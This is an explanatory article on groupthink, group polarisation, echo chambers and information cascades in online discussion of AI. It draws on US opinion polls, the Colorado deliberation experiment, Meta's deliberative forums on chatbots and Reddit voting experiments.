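# Groupthink and secondhand opinion about AI in online discussion

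## Firsthand knowledge, hearsay and group opinion about AI

Most people who hold a view about artificial intelligence (AI) cannot check the technical claims behind it. They get those claims from the news, friends, and the forums, feeds and comment threads where like-minded people tend to gather. Enthusiasts, sceptics and people who fear a catastrophe all accuse one another of groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the early 1970s for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over testing their decisions. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how a group came to agree and what its members could know.

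A dental receptionist who has never studied AI might read about a hundred posts on it. Some describe a chatbot inventing a court case or a programmer finishing a month's work in an afternoon, and in others a stranger confidently explains that machines will kill everyone. She can learn from these posts which claims are circulating and how people in that part of the internet feel about them. If a post links to the judge's order, she can also learn that a chatbot has invented a case at least once. But she can't tell from the posts how often this happens, because people post about surprises and leave out routine uses, such as a chatbot getting train times right.

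If a reader finds a hundred posts making the same claim about AI, many of them will go back to the same article or screenshot. Counting them as separate confirmations is a mistake known as correlation neglect. If *n* reports are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is only as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reports. With a hundred posts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or a little under five. Even a thousand posts would be equivalent to fewer than five independent reports.

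### Groupthink and its critics

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a book about American foreign-policy decisions, Janis described groupthink as a way of thinking that takes hold in a cohesive group when its members want unanimity more than a realistic look at the alternatives. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 John F. Kennedy's government sent some 1,400 Cuban exiles to invade Cuba, and Fidel Castro's forces beat them within days. The planners had assumed that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about eighty miles away, across swamp. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had put his objections in writing but said little in the meetings, and Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him that the president had made up his mind. Janis thought that Schlesinger had censored himself and that Robert Kennedy had acted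 as a "mindguard", someone who shields the leader from awkward doubts. These are two of his eight symptoms of groupthink.

Janis's account is persuasive as history, but he mostly chose fiascos and then looked for groupthink in them. He included two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, for contrast. Experimenters also had trouble confirming his theory. When Matie Flowers tested it on student teams in 1977, teams whose leaders pushed their own solution early came up with fewer options and used fewer of the available facts. Team cohesion, which Janis had considered the central factor, made no reliable difference.

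Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller (1993) reviewed two decades of groupthink research in *Beyond Fiasco*. They found that most of the support came from case studies written with hindsight, and that experiments had tested only pieces of the model, with mixed results at best. A year later, Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled the experiments on cohesion and found that it tended to harm decisions when it came from members liking one another and to help when it came from commitment to the task. Many people do show symptoms of groupthink, such as keeping quiet in a meeting, but the theory that closeness causes these symptoms, which then spoil the decision, lacks good support.

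An online forum would fit Janis's groupthink model badly even if the evidence were better. Kennedy's advisers were a small circle who knew one another, had a leader to please and had to agree on a plan by a deadline. A forum about AI may have a hundred thousand members under pseudonyms, most of whom never post, and it makes no collective decisions. A member who disagrees can leave, which is much harder for a presidential adviser. A forum's moderators or an AI company's leaders may be closer to the groups Janis described.

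Two other mechanisms require much less to occur. In group polarisation, people who already lean towards the same view move towards a more extreme version of it just by discussing it. In an information cascade, each person copies earlier choices and ignores what they themselves know, which can happen wherever a site shows users how others have voted. Members of a polarised group believe the stronger claim, but many people in a cascade may have evidence against the claim that they never post, so a reader may learn almost nothing from the thousandth upvote.

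### Bubbles, echo chambers and trust

What a group does with outsiders matters as much as how its members treat one another. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew the useful distinction in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an epistemic bubble, people simply do not hear other views, often by accident: their friends share one kind of article, and nobody meant to leave the rest out. In an echo chamber people may hear the other side perfectly well, but they have learned in advance to distrust anyone who speaks for it. (Many empirical studies use "echo chamber" more loosely, for any mostly like-minded contact.)

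Showing people an article they had missed can burst a bubble. In an echo chamber, the same article may make things worse, because members have already been warned that outsiders would say exactly this, and each outsider who does makes that warning look better founded. AI sceptics might learn that anyone who finds a chatbot useful has a financial stake in AI, and enthusiasts that every critic last tried the technology in 2023. On a forum about catastrophic risk, members might dismiss any calm researcher as protecting a salary. Each suspicion is sometimes right, and readers should allow for the financial interest of an AI company's employee. Suspicion becomes a problem when no evidence could lead members to trust an outsider.

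Everyone has to rely on what other people know, so trust itself cannot be the problem. *Epistemic Dependence* (John Hardwig, 1985) argues this, using as its main example a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and some could not have judged the parts that others did. Hardwig reasons that if A has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe a claim, then A has good reason to believe it too, even if A could not follow B's evidence. He concludes that a person who insists on working everything out alone will often end up with cruder and worse-tested beliefs than one who defers. Scientists also depend on others outside their own specialism. A researcher who trains language models, for example, may well take figures for the power use of data centres from someone else.

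A secondhand opinion about AI is only as reliable as its original source and the people who passed it on. A non-expert is most likely to go wrong in judging whether the source is an expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman wrote that a novice can look at an expert's track record and interests, and at whether other experts agree, but he warned that agreement adds little when the others have merely repeated the first. Readers of a forum thread can seldom check any of these things and usually see only how many people approved of a comment.

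### Who counts as informed

Someone who "knows about AI" may use it, understand how it works, or know the field it is changing. People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A radiologist who has never opened a chatbot can say which missed tumours would matter. A machine-learning engineer can explain how a model learns from data without knowing what a hospital does with a false alarm. A receptionist who uses a chatbot every day to write letters to patients can judge how well it writes them, but may not know how well it does other tasks.

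Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* suggests that using AI does little to improve people's understanding of it. The July 2026 survey asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Daily users were much more likely than adults overall to say they understood the basics of AI (82% versus 59%), but their average score was almost the same (49% versus 48%). If respondents had to choose one answer or the other for every statement, random guessing would have scored about as well. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, concluded that use raises confidence much faster than knowledge, though confident people may also be more likely to start using AI. The respondents were not a random sample, which matters more for the exact percentages than for the gap between confidence and score.

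Everyday use of AI still teaches people something, although direct expertise comes from research, building and systematic testing. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults about "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up. More of them said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real (53%) than said they had heard people say that AI makes things up (47%). Seeing one such answer proves that they occur, but it doesn't show how often, or whether this year's models produce fewer than last year's. Answering those questions requires systematic testing.

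The word "critic" also covers opposing views. Some critics think AI works too poorly. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of *The AI Con* (2025), holds that chatbots string words together without understanding them and that companies oversell the result. Others think AI works too well, or soon will. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, fears systems that become more intelligent than people and escape their control. Both are informed critics with relevant research behind them, but they disagree about what the machines can do. A person can consistently hold a bit of each view, for instance that a hiring system works poorly and that firms will use it anyway, but someone who applauds every anti-AI post is often endorsing claims that contradict each other.

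### What Americans think, and where they hear it

Opinion polls mostly don't separate the two kinds of critic. Still, the best short summary of American opinion in late 2026 is Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). Writing for the research site Our World in Data, he compared five surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out the many polls that anyone can sign up for. All five found more negative views than positive ones, although the size of the gap clearly depends on the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. In Quinnipiac University's survey, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse, with only about one in ten giving neither answer.

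Americans' concern about AI rose mostly in a single year. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the first reading after ChatGPT became popular. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Opinion on narrower matters can move much faster. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026 among almost entirely the same people, while their general expectations of AI hardly changed.

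Unlike the other polls, the University of South Carolina's *AI Assistants Are Rewriting Communication, Trust, and Work* reported that positive views of AI's effect on society had reached a majority by December 2025. One conflicting series does not outweigh five random samples, but it is a reason to treat any single number with care. American opinion also does not represent opinion worldwide. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

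Some Americans certainly fear AI that works too well. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% said somewhat or very. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That may read a little too much into the result, since the question itself suggests the threat to respondents, and being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen is a mild view.

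Polls only hint at how much opinion about AI is hearsay. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, but 51% did not use chatbots. People who don't use AI are more pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country and 9% expected a positive one, while heavy users split evenly at 29% each. Lack of experience may cause this pessimism, but people who dislike AI may just as easily avoid using it. Eom and colleagues found that 49% put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, but only 24% put the risk to themselves that high. This fits Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook's 1984 argument that media reports shift people's sense of danger to society more than their sense of danger to themselves, although the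 gap may also reflect people's tendency to think that bad things happen to others.

The most suggestive figures come from Rutgers, which found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, the shares were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Cues from politicians and partisan media seem a likelier cause than changes in how well chatbots worked for each party's voters, though the survey did not test for such cues.

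The most useful recent survey of where people hear about AI is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which polled 2,000 US adults. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI, hosts it on its website, which is a reason to be more cautious about the policy questions than about this one. Social media was the most common source, followed by traditional news media and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, though, people most trusted university researchers and international bodies, and one in five trusted nobody. "Social media" is also a broad category that includes both a newspaper article shared by a friend and an anonymous rant.

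In the same survey, people who wanted companies to press ahead with AI as capable as human experts were more likely than others to get their information from AI companies, while those most opposed were more likely not to look for information at all. Company material may have persuaded the first group, or they may have sought it out because they already held that view. Similarly, a like-minded online community may have changed the people who joined (influence) or attracted people who already agreed (selection). A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish influence from selection.

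## Colorado's like-minded groups and the deliberative polls on AI

An experimenter can isolate the influence of discussion by recording the opinions of people who already agree, before and after they talk to each other. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) described doing this with 63 Colorado citizens in 2005. They recruited liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs, and checked that the volunteers matched their town's political reputation. For example, they excluded Boulder volunteers who liked Dick Cheney, the Republican vice-president.

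The volunteers met in ten groups, most with six members and each drawn from a single town. They discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty against global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action (giving preference to members of disadvantaged groups) and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person first rated the proposals privately on a ten-point scale. The group then discussed each proposal for around fifteen minutes and tried to agree on a verdict. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals privately again.

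On all three questions, Boulder's residents became more liberal and Colorado Springs residents became more conservative. Views shifted most on the climate treaty. Boulder's average was already about nine out of ten and had little room to rise, but the Colorado Springs average fell from about five, the middle of the scale, to about three. The gap between the towns grew from roughly four points to more than six. Participants probably also relied on secondhand opinion most for the treaty question, since few of them could have checked the climate science.

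Members of each group also ended up with more similar views. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) later stressed in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the anonymous ratings became more extreme and more alike, so people were not just being polite in front of their neighbours. Still, there were only ten groups, and asking for a joint verdict may have pushed members to agree. The experiment also had no mixed groups, so it cannot show what Boulder's liberals would have thought after talking with the conservatives.

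### Why discussion pushes people further

James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across the effect in 1961. He gave people stories about a choice between a safe option and a riskier, more rewarding one, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. He asked them for the lowest odds of success at which they would recommend the risk. After discussion, groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists named this the "risky shift", although some of the stories reliably made groups more cautious.

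Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni explained the puzzle in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969). They had French secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom the students rather liked, and Americans, whom they rather disliked. Afterwards, the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans, though neither topic involved risk. Stoner's groups had become bolder because their members already leaned towards boldness, and groups that leaned towards caution became more cautious.

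The simplest explanation is that people in a like-minded group hear new arguments, and most of those arguments support the view the group already holds. Suppose five people dislike AI art. Each knows two arguments against it and one for it, but they don't all know the same ones, and together they know six against and two for. One has read that companies trained image generators on artists' work without asking, and another has a friend who lost commissions. If they share everything they know, each ends up with six arguments against and two for. Each person's margin against AI art grows from one argument to four, without anyone lying or giving in to pressure.

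The five critics of AI art may be mistaken if they treat their six arguments against it and two for it as a fair sample of the arguments that exist. Suppose five fans have six arguments for AI art and two against, and each camp's two concessions are among the other camp's six arguments. After talking in separate rooms, the members of each camp have four more arguments for their own side than against it. If all ten people talk in one room instead, everyone ends up with six arguments on each side.

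The example assumes that people count arguments and share all of them. If they went by proportions instead, the first group would move only from two-thirds against to three-quarters against. Real groups also share fewer of their arguments. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups spend much of their time on information that every member already has. People who hear the same argument from three members can then count it as three arguments, an error called correlation neglect.

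People can also shift without hearing any arguments, by comparing themselves with others. Suppose a woman who considers herself more sceptical about AI than most people joins a forum where nearly everyone is at least as sceptical as she is. To stand out as a sceptic there, she has to become more sceptical. If several members do this, the group's average rises, which gives the others the same reason to shift. David Myers tested the idea in 1978 by showing people how others had answered, without any discussion, and found that this could push their answers further in the direction they already favoured.

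John Turner and his colleagues proposed a third cause, group identity. They argued that people who think of themselves as members of a group move towards the position that best represents it, and that this position depends on which rivals they have in mind. For example, on a scale of opposition to AI from 0 to 10, a group's members might stand at 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a rival group's at 1, 2 and 3. Turner's measure divides a position's average distance from the rivals by its average distance from the other members. The four members score 1.5, 3, 3.75 and 3, so 7 represents the group best, and the theory predicts that the others will move towards it even though the group's average is 6.5. If the rivals stood at 10 instead, the member at 6 would score highest and the group would become milder. On this account, a forum of AI critics should grow more extreme while it argues with enthusiasts, but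 not necessarily while it argues with people who oppose AI even more strongly.

Daniel Isenberg compared the first two explanations in *Group Polarization* (1986), a meta-analysis of 21 articles containing 33 independent effects. The average correlation with the shift was 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Squaring these figures shows that arguments alone could account for about 56% of the variation and social comparison alone for about 19%. He concluded that both operate, usually together, and that arguments matter more. The figure for arguments may be somewhat too high, because people who have changed their minds may remember or list more arguments for their new view. Turner's main experiments on group identity came after Isenberg's review, so the review has no comparable figure for that explanation.

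### Strangers at a keyboard

Forum members usually cannot see one another and often do not know one another's names. Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee (1990) tested whether this matters in *De-individuation and Group Polarization in Computer-Mediated Communication*. They had psychology students discuss political questions by computer in groups of three. Some sat in the same room and could see each other, while others sat alone. The experimenters encouraged some students to think of themselves as members of a group and others as individuals. Students moved furthest towards the group's view when they sat alone and thought of themselves as group members. Those who sat alone and thought of themselves as individuals did not show this shift. Anonymity therefore strengthened whichever identity the students had in mind, but did not push them to extremes by itself.

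Choon-Ling Sia, Bernard Tan and Kwok-Kee Wei (2002) ran two further experiments for *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication*. Groups polarised more when members could not see one another, and more again when the experimenters removed their names. Removing only their voices made no clear difference. In the transcripts, members who had less sense of other people's presence came up with more new arguments and tried harder to outdo one another, which may explain the greater polarisation. The new arguments fit the persuasive arguments theory, and the attempts to outdo one another fit social comparison.

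A forum about AI resembles the condition in which Spears and his colleagues saw the largest shift, because its members cannot see each other and the community's name is at the top of every page. But forum members also have usernames with a history, can stay for years and can look things up before replying. The laboratory results are a good reason to expect polarisation in such a forum, but they don't reliably show how much to expect. Researchers who altered real people's social media feeds have mostly found much smaller changes in attitude.

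### Fishkin's reply

The title of the Colorado paper was a dig at James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In *Deliberation Day* (2004), Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman had proposed a national holiday on which Americans would meet to discuss the issues before each presidential election. If discussion makes people more extreme, such a holiday could do the same to the whole country. Fishkin had also invented the Deliberative Poll, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again.

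Fishkin replied in *When the People Speak* (2009) that the Colorado groups had lacked nearly everything that makes deliberation work. His polls put people with different views in the same small groups, give them a briefing that covers both sides, and use moderators who stop confident people from taking over. Participants answer in private and do not have to agree on a verdict, so they have less reason to keep up with the group. In the AI art example, a mixed group and a balanced briefing would supply the missing arguments, and a moderator would encourage quiet members to voice them.

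Cass Sunstein, one of the three Colorado experimenters, had accepted much of this before the experiment. In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), he attributed the different results of Fishkin's polls to these same features. He was concerned about places that lack them. Sunstein (2009) wrote that separated groups can discredit what outsiders know and think, so that nothing interrupts the shift as members keep talking. This is close to what Nguyen calls an echo chamber. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which setting ordinary political talk resembles.

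The best evidence for Fishkin's side is *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), in which Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 21 Deliberative Polls. Across 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, they found no routine or strong movement towards extremes. If anything, groups became very slightly more moderate and slightly more alike. Fishkin has a stake in the result, but the study covers far more cases than the Colorado experiment, in which ten groups discussed three questions.

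Two Finnish experiments help show which features matter. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) grouped people with similar views on immigration, but gave them a briefing, rules for discussion and a facilitator. The groups that opposed immigration became more tolerant of it. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) then compared like-minded groups with and without rules and a facilitator, on the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Only the groups without them polarised. A group may therefore not need opponents present to avoid polarising, if somebody makes sure that it considers their arguments.

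### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sponsored a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave, using Fishkin's method. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, designed and ran the event with Stanford's lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third of them expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 people, of whom 1,545 took part and completed the final survey. A control group of 1,108 others answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

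It is hard to accept Chang and colleagues' claim that the participants were highly representative of their countries. About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Pew Research Center surveys found that only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, and 23% by February 2024. Weighting by age, sex and education does not correct for the unusual interest in chatbots among people who spend a weekend discussing them. The control group came from the same pool of interested people, but its members only had to fill in a second survey, and 74% did, while 39% of those invited to the forum attended.

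The participants considered 38 proposals, using materials that gave arguments for and against each. An outside advisory committee had checked these materials. Software moderated the discussions instead of a person. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group on to the next item. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

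Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10. In each country, one proposal had the largest change after subtracting the change in the control group.

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
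| Spain | Chatbots may use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

More than a third of the American change also occurred in the control group, whose members had discussed nothing, perhaps because they had thought about the question since the first survey or had seen news about AI. More than half of the German difference came from a fall in the control group rather than a rise among participants, so it is weak evidence that the forum changed minds.

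On most proposals, opinion moved more as it did in Colorado than one would expect from Fishkin's reply. Across the four countries, 28 changes on the 0 to 10 scale differed from the control group's by a statistically significant amount. In 20 of them, participants moved further towards the side of the midpoint where their average already was. An exception was the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge. Americans began slightly in favour (44% to 36%) and ended clearly opposed (52% to 34%), whereas group polarisation would have made them more favourable.

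This does not show that the forum affected people the way the Colorado Springs discussions did. Most of the 20 differences were between about half a point and one point, and several of the averages started barely above the midpoint. Many of the proposals also included a safeguard, such as the user's right to delete a chat history, and people may reasonably support a safeguard more after learning about the problem it addresses. National averages can also shift without any change in how small groups behave, and Chang and colleagues did not report whether opinions within each small group became more uniform.

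People who had used chatbots and people who had not are a closer comparison with the two Colorado towns. Their views generally moved towards each other, particularly in the United States, where users had been 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots in any way they like. But in Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike roughly doubled, from 7 to 14 points. Still, the general convergence is what Fishkin would expect when people with different views discuss an issue together.

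Participants also learned about AI. The share who could say what a chatbot's "hallucination" is rose from 34% to 50% among Americans and from 40% to 60% among Germans. Brazilians learned less, and did slightly worse than before on how chatbots work. Discussion probably moves people most on unfamiliar subjects. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues had half the participants in a New Haven poll discuss an airport's expansion first and the other half start with the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Discussion changed opinions about revenue sharing, which was an obscure issue, but hardly changed them about the airport, which the area had argued about for years. In 2023, chatbots were still relatively unfamiliar. By late 2026 many people have firmer opinions about AI, so a repeat of the forum might well move them less.

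### Later rounds and the companies that pay for them

Meta and Stanford ran another forum in October 2024 about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, five more companies, including Microsoft, joined Meta for a round in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. The participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to those uses if, for example, a person had to approve the final step. The lab has announced a 2026 round with more companies.

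Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the country and 52 Coloradans discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The lab again used control groups, with 273 and 67 members. Unlike the company forums, this poll dealt with legal duties that AI companies would have to meet.

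Meta paid for forums about its own products, but there is little sign that it slanted the briefings or buried unwelcome results. In 2023, participants turned against an arrangement that would suit a company that wants more data, and the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. Meta's own account of the 2025 round, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), includes the participants' caution about medical and financial tasks.

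The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Meta picked the four countries in 2023, and the proposals all concerned how a chatbot should treat its users. None addressed whether companies should build more powerful systems, how fast, or who should bear the costs. A participant who thought Meta should not make chatbots at all would have found no proposal expressing that view. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country, but Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group only on the proposals. The rise may therefore be partly due to the forum's subject, or to more participants having tried a chatbot by the end.

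Sponsors can also interpret the results as confirming what they hoped. In the lab's announcement of the 2025 results, the chief AI officer of Cohere, one of the companies involved, said that the public's views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls instead for a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to address how fast the technology should advance. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a more modest alternative in local government. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on the county's own use of AI and approved 35 recommendations. The county chose the question there too, but it was not selling the product, and the residents also considered the environmental footprint of data centres.

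### What a subreddit lacks

A subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit, has almost none of the features that Fishkin credits. Its members choose to join, often because they already like or dislike its subject. Nobody gives newcomers a balanced briefing, although many subreddits have a pinned guide, usually written by people who share the community's outlook. Visiting experts tend to come one at a time and by invitation, whereas Stanford's panels put competing experts side by side. Members give their opinions in public, and other people's votes affect which comments they see first.

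Subreddit moderators do a different job from those in a Deliberative Poll. They are volunteers who remove posts and ban people who break the rules. They don't normally ask the silent majority what it thinks, or stop a discussion because nobody has given the other side's best argument. Even a scrupulously fair subreddit moderator could find nothing to delete in the AI art example. Subreddit members don't have to reach a joint verdict, which is the only clear way in which a subreddit resembles a Deliberative Poll and not the Colorado groups.

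A forum can change its rules much more easily than its membership, and the Finnish experiments suggest that changing the rules may be enough to make a difference. On r/changemyview, a large subreddit for people who want to hear opposing views, anyone who replies directly to a post must challenge some part of the author's view. An AI forum could adopt the same rule for one thread a week without recruiting any opponents. However, its members would have to state objections to their own position, and people who have seen those objections only as jokes may state them badly.

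## How early votes steer a forum's judgement

People in the Colorado groups swayed one another by talking. On Reddit and similar sites, the score beside a comment (its up-votes minus its down-votes) may sway people before they read the comment. A high score doesn't prove that early voters influenced later ones, because good comments also attract votes on their merits. An experimenter has to assign votes at random to separate the two effects.

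*Social Influence Bias* (2013), by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, describes a five-month experiment on an unnamed news-sharing site similar to Reddit. Out of 101,281 new comments, the researchers gave about 4,000 a false up-vote and about 2,000 a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the next person to see an untouched comment. Later voters did not vote the falsely up-voted comments down more often, and the comments' final scores were 25% higher on average.

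The average score on the site was only 1.9, so a 25% rise is about half a point, but a few comments gained much more. Comments with a false up-vote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, as Aral wrote in *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

False down-votes had no lasting effect. They led to more down-votes, but also to even more up-votes from people who seem to have thought the low score unfair. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who studies social influence, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if people on the site generally preferred to vote up. Many more readers would then be willing to cancel a false down-vote than a false up-vote.

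### The same test on Reddit

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger did not find this asymmetry on Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked a new post every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, with equal probability. A second program did the same for comments. They recorded each score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

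| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Effect of one up-vote on the average final score | +11% | No significant change |
| Effect of one down-vote on the average final score | −5% | −37% |

Redditors did not fully correct false down-votes, which harmed comments most. Glenski and Weninger attribute the difference from Muchnik's site to ranking. Muchnik's site listed the newest comments first, so a comment's score could change what people thought of it but not whether they saw it. Reddit moves high-scoring comments up the page and, at the time, showed only 200 per thread by default. One down-vote could therefore hide a new comment from people who would have corrected its score. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because they had not recorded each comment's position on the page. The percentages are also rough, because most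 posts ended with a score of two or less, while a few reached the thousands and strongly affected the averages.

If Reddit still works this way, unpopular opinions about AI are at a disadvantage there. Someone who posts a well-sourced defence of data centres in a forum of AI critics, or a chatbot's failed test in a forum of enthusiasts, could lose most of their readers as soon as one member down-votes the comment. However, researchers in a newer study of down-votes, reported by PsyPost, found no sign that people abandoned the communities that had voted them down.

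### Eight music charts

A forum thread happens only once, so nobody can check whether the top comment would have won with different early voters. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same contest eight times at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random between eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

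In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who had chosen alone. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among the people who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, much as Reddit lists comments by score, success became even more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still had some effect, since the songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well.

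In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) studied another 12,207 people and showed some of them an upside-down chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best ones recovered. An excellent comment may therefore survive a bad start, but luck probably matters more for the many that are merely decent.

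### How two votes can settle a thread

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used a simple model to show how sensible people who learn from one another's choices can still settle on the wrong answer. This matters more for claims about AI, which are usually true or false, than for taste in songs, where following others does little harm.

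Suppose someone posts that an update has made a popular chatbot worse at arithmetic. The claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each reader has tried a few sums on the chatbot, which gives them a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Readers arrive one by one and see the earlier votes but not the hints behind them. Each reader upvotes the claim if it seems more likely to be true than false, and downvotes it if it seems more likely to be false. If the evidence is balanced, they toss a coin.

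Suppose the claim is true. The first reader has only a hint to go on and votes up with probability 0.7. The second reader can infer the first reader's hint from the vote. They vote the same way if their own hint agrees with it, and toss a coin if it disagrees, because the two hints cancel out. After an up-vote, the second reader votes up if their hint is favourable (0.7), or if it is unfavourable and the coin lands on "up" (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15).

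| First two votes | Calculation, if the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) | 0.595 |
| Both down | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) | 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 | 0.21 |

Suppose the first two readers voted up, but the third reader's sums all came out right, which suggests that the claim is false. The probability of two up-votes is 0.595 if the claim is true and 0.195 if it is false. The probability of an unfavourable hint is 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Multiplying gives 0.1785 for "true" and 0.1365 for "false", so the claim is still 57% likely to be true, and the third reader votes up despite their own evidence.

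The fourth reader knows that the third would have voted up regardless, and so learns nothing from that vote. This leaves them in the same position as the third reader, so they also vote up, as does everyone after them. This is called an information cascade. Two early down-votes start a cascade in the wrong direction in the same way. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third reader is in the same position as the first.

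The probability that a thread eventually ends in a wrong cascade is the sum of the probabilities that one starts after two votes, after four, after six and so on:

0.195 + 0.21 × 0.195 + 0.21² × 0.195 + … = 0.195/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

About 25% of threads therefore end up wrong, however many people vote. A reader who relied only on their own sums would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand votes are only slightly more reliable than one reader working alone. If 101 readers voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong only about once in 77,000 threads. Those readers would be no better informed, but each vote would be based on the reader's own sums.

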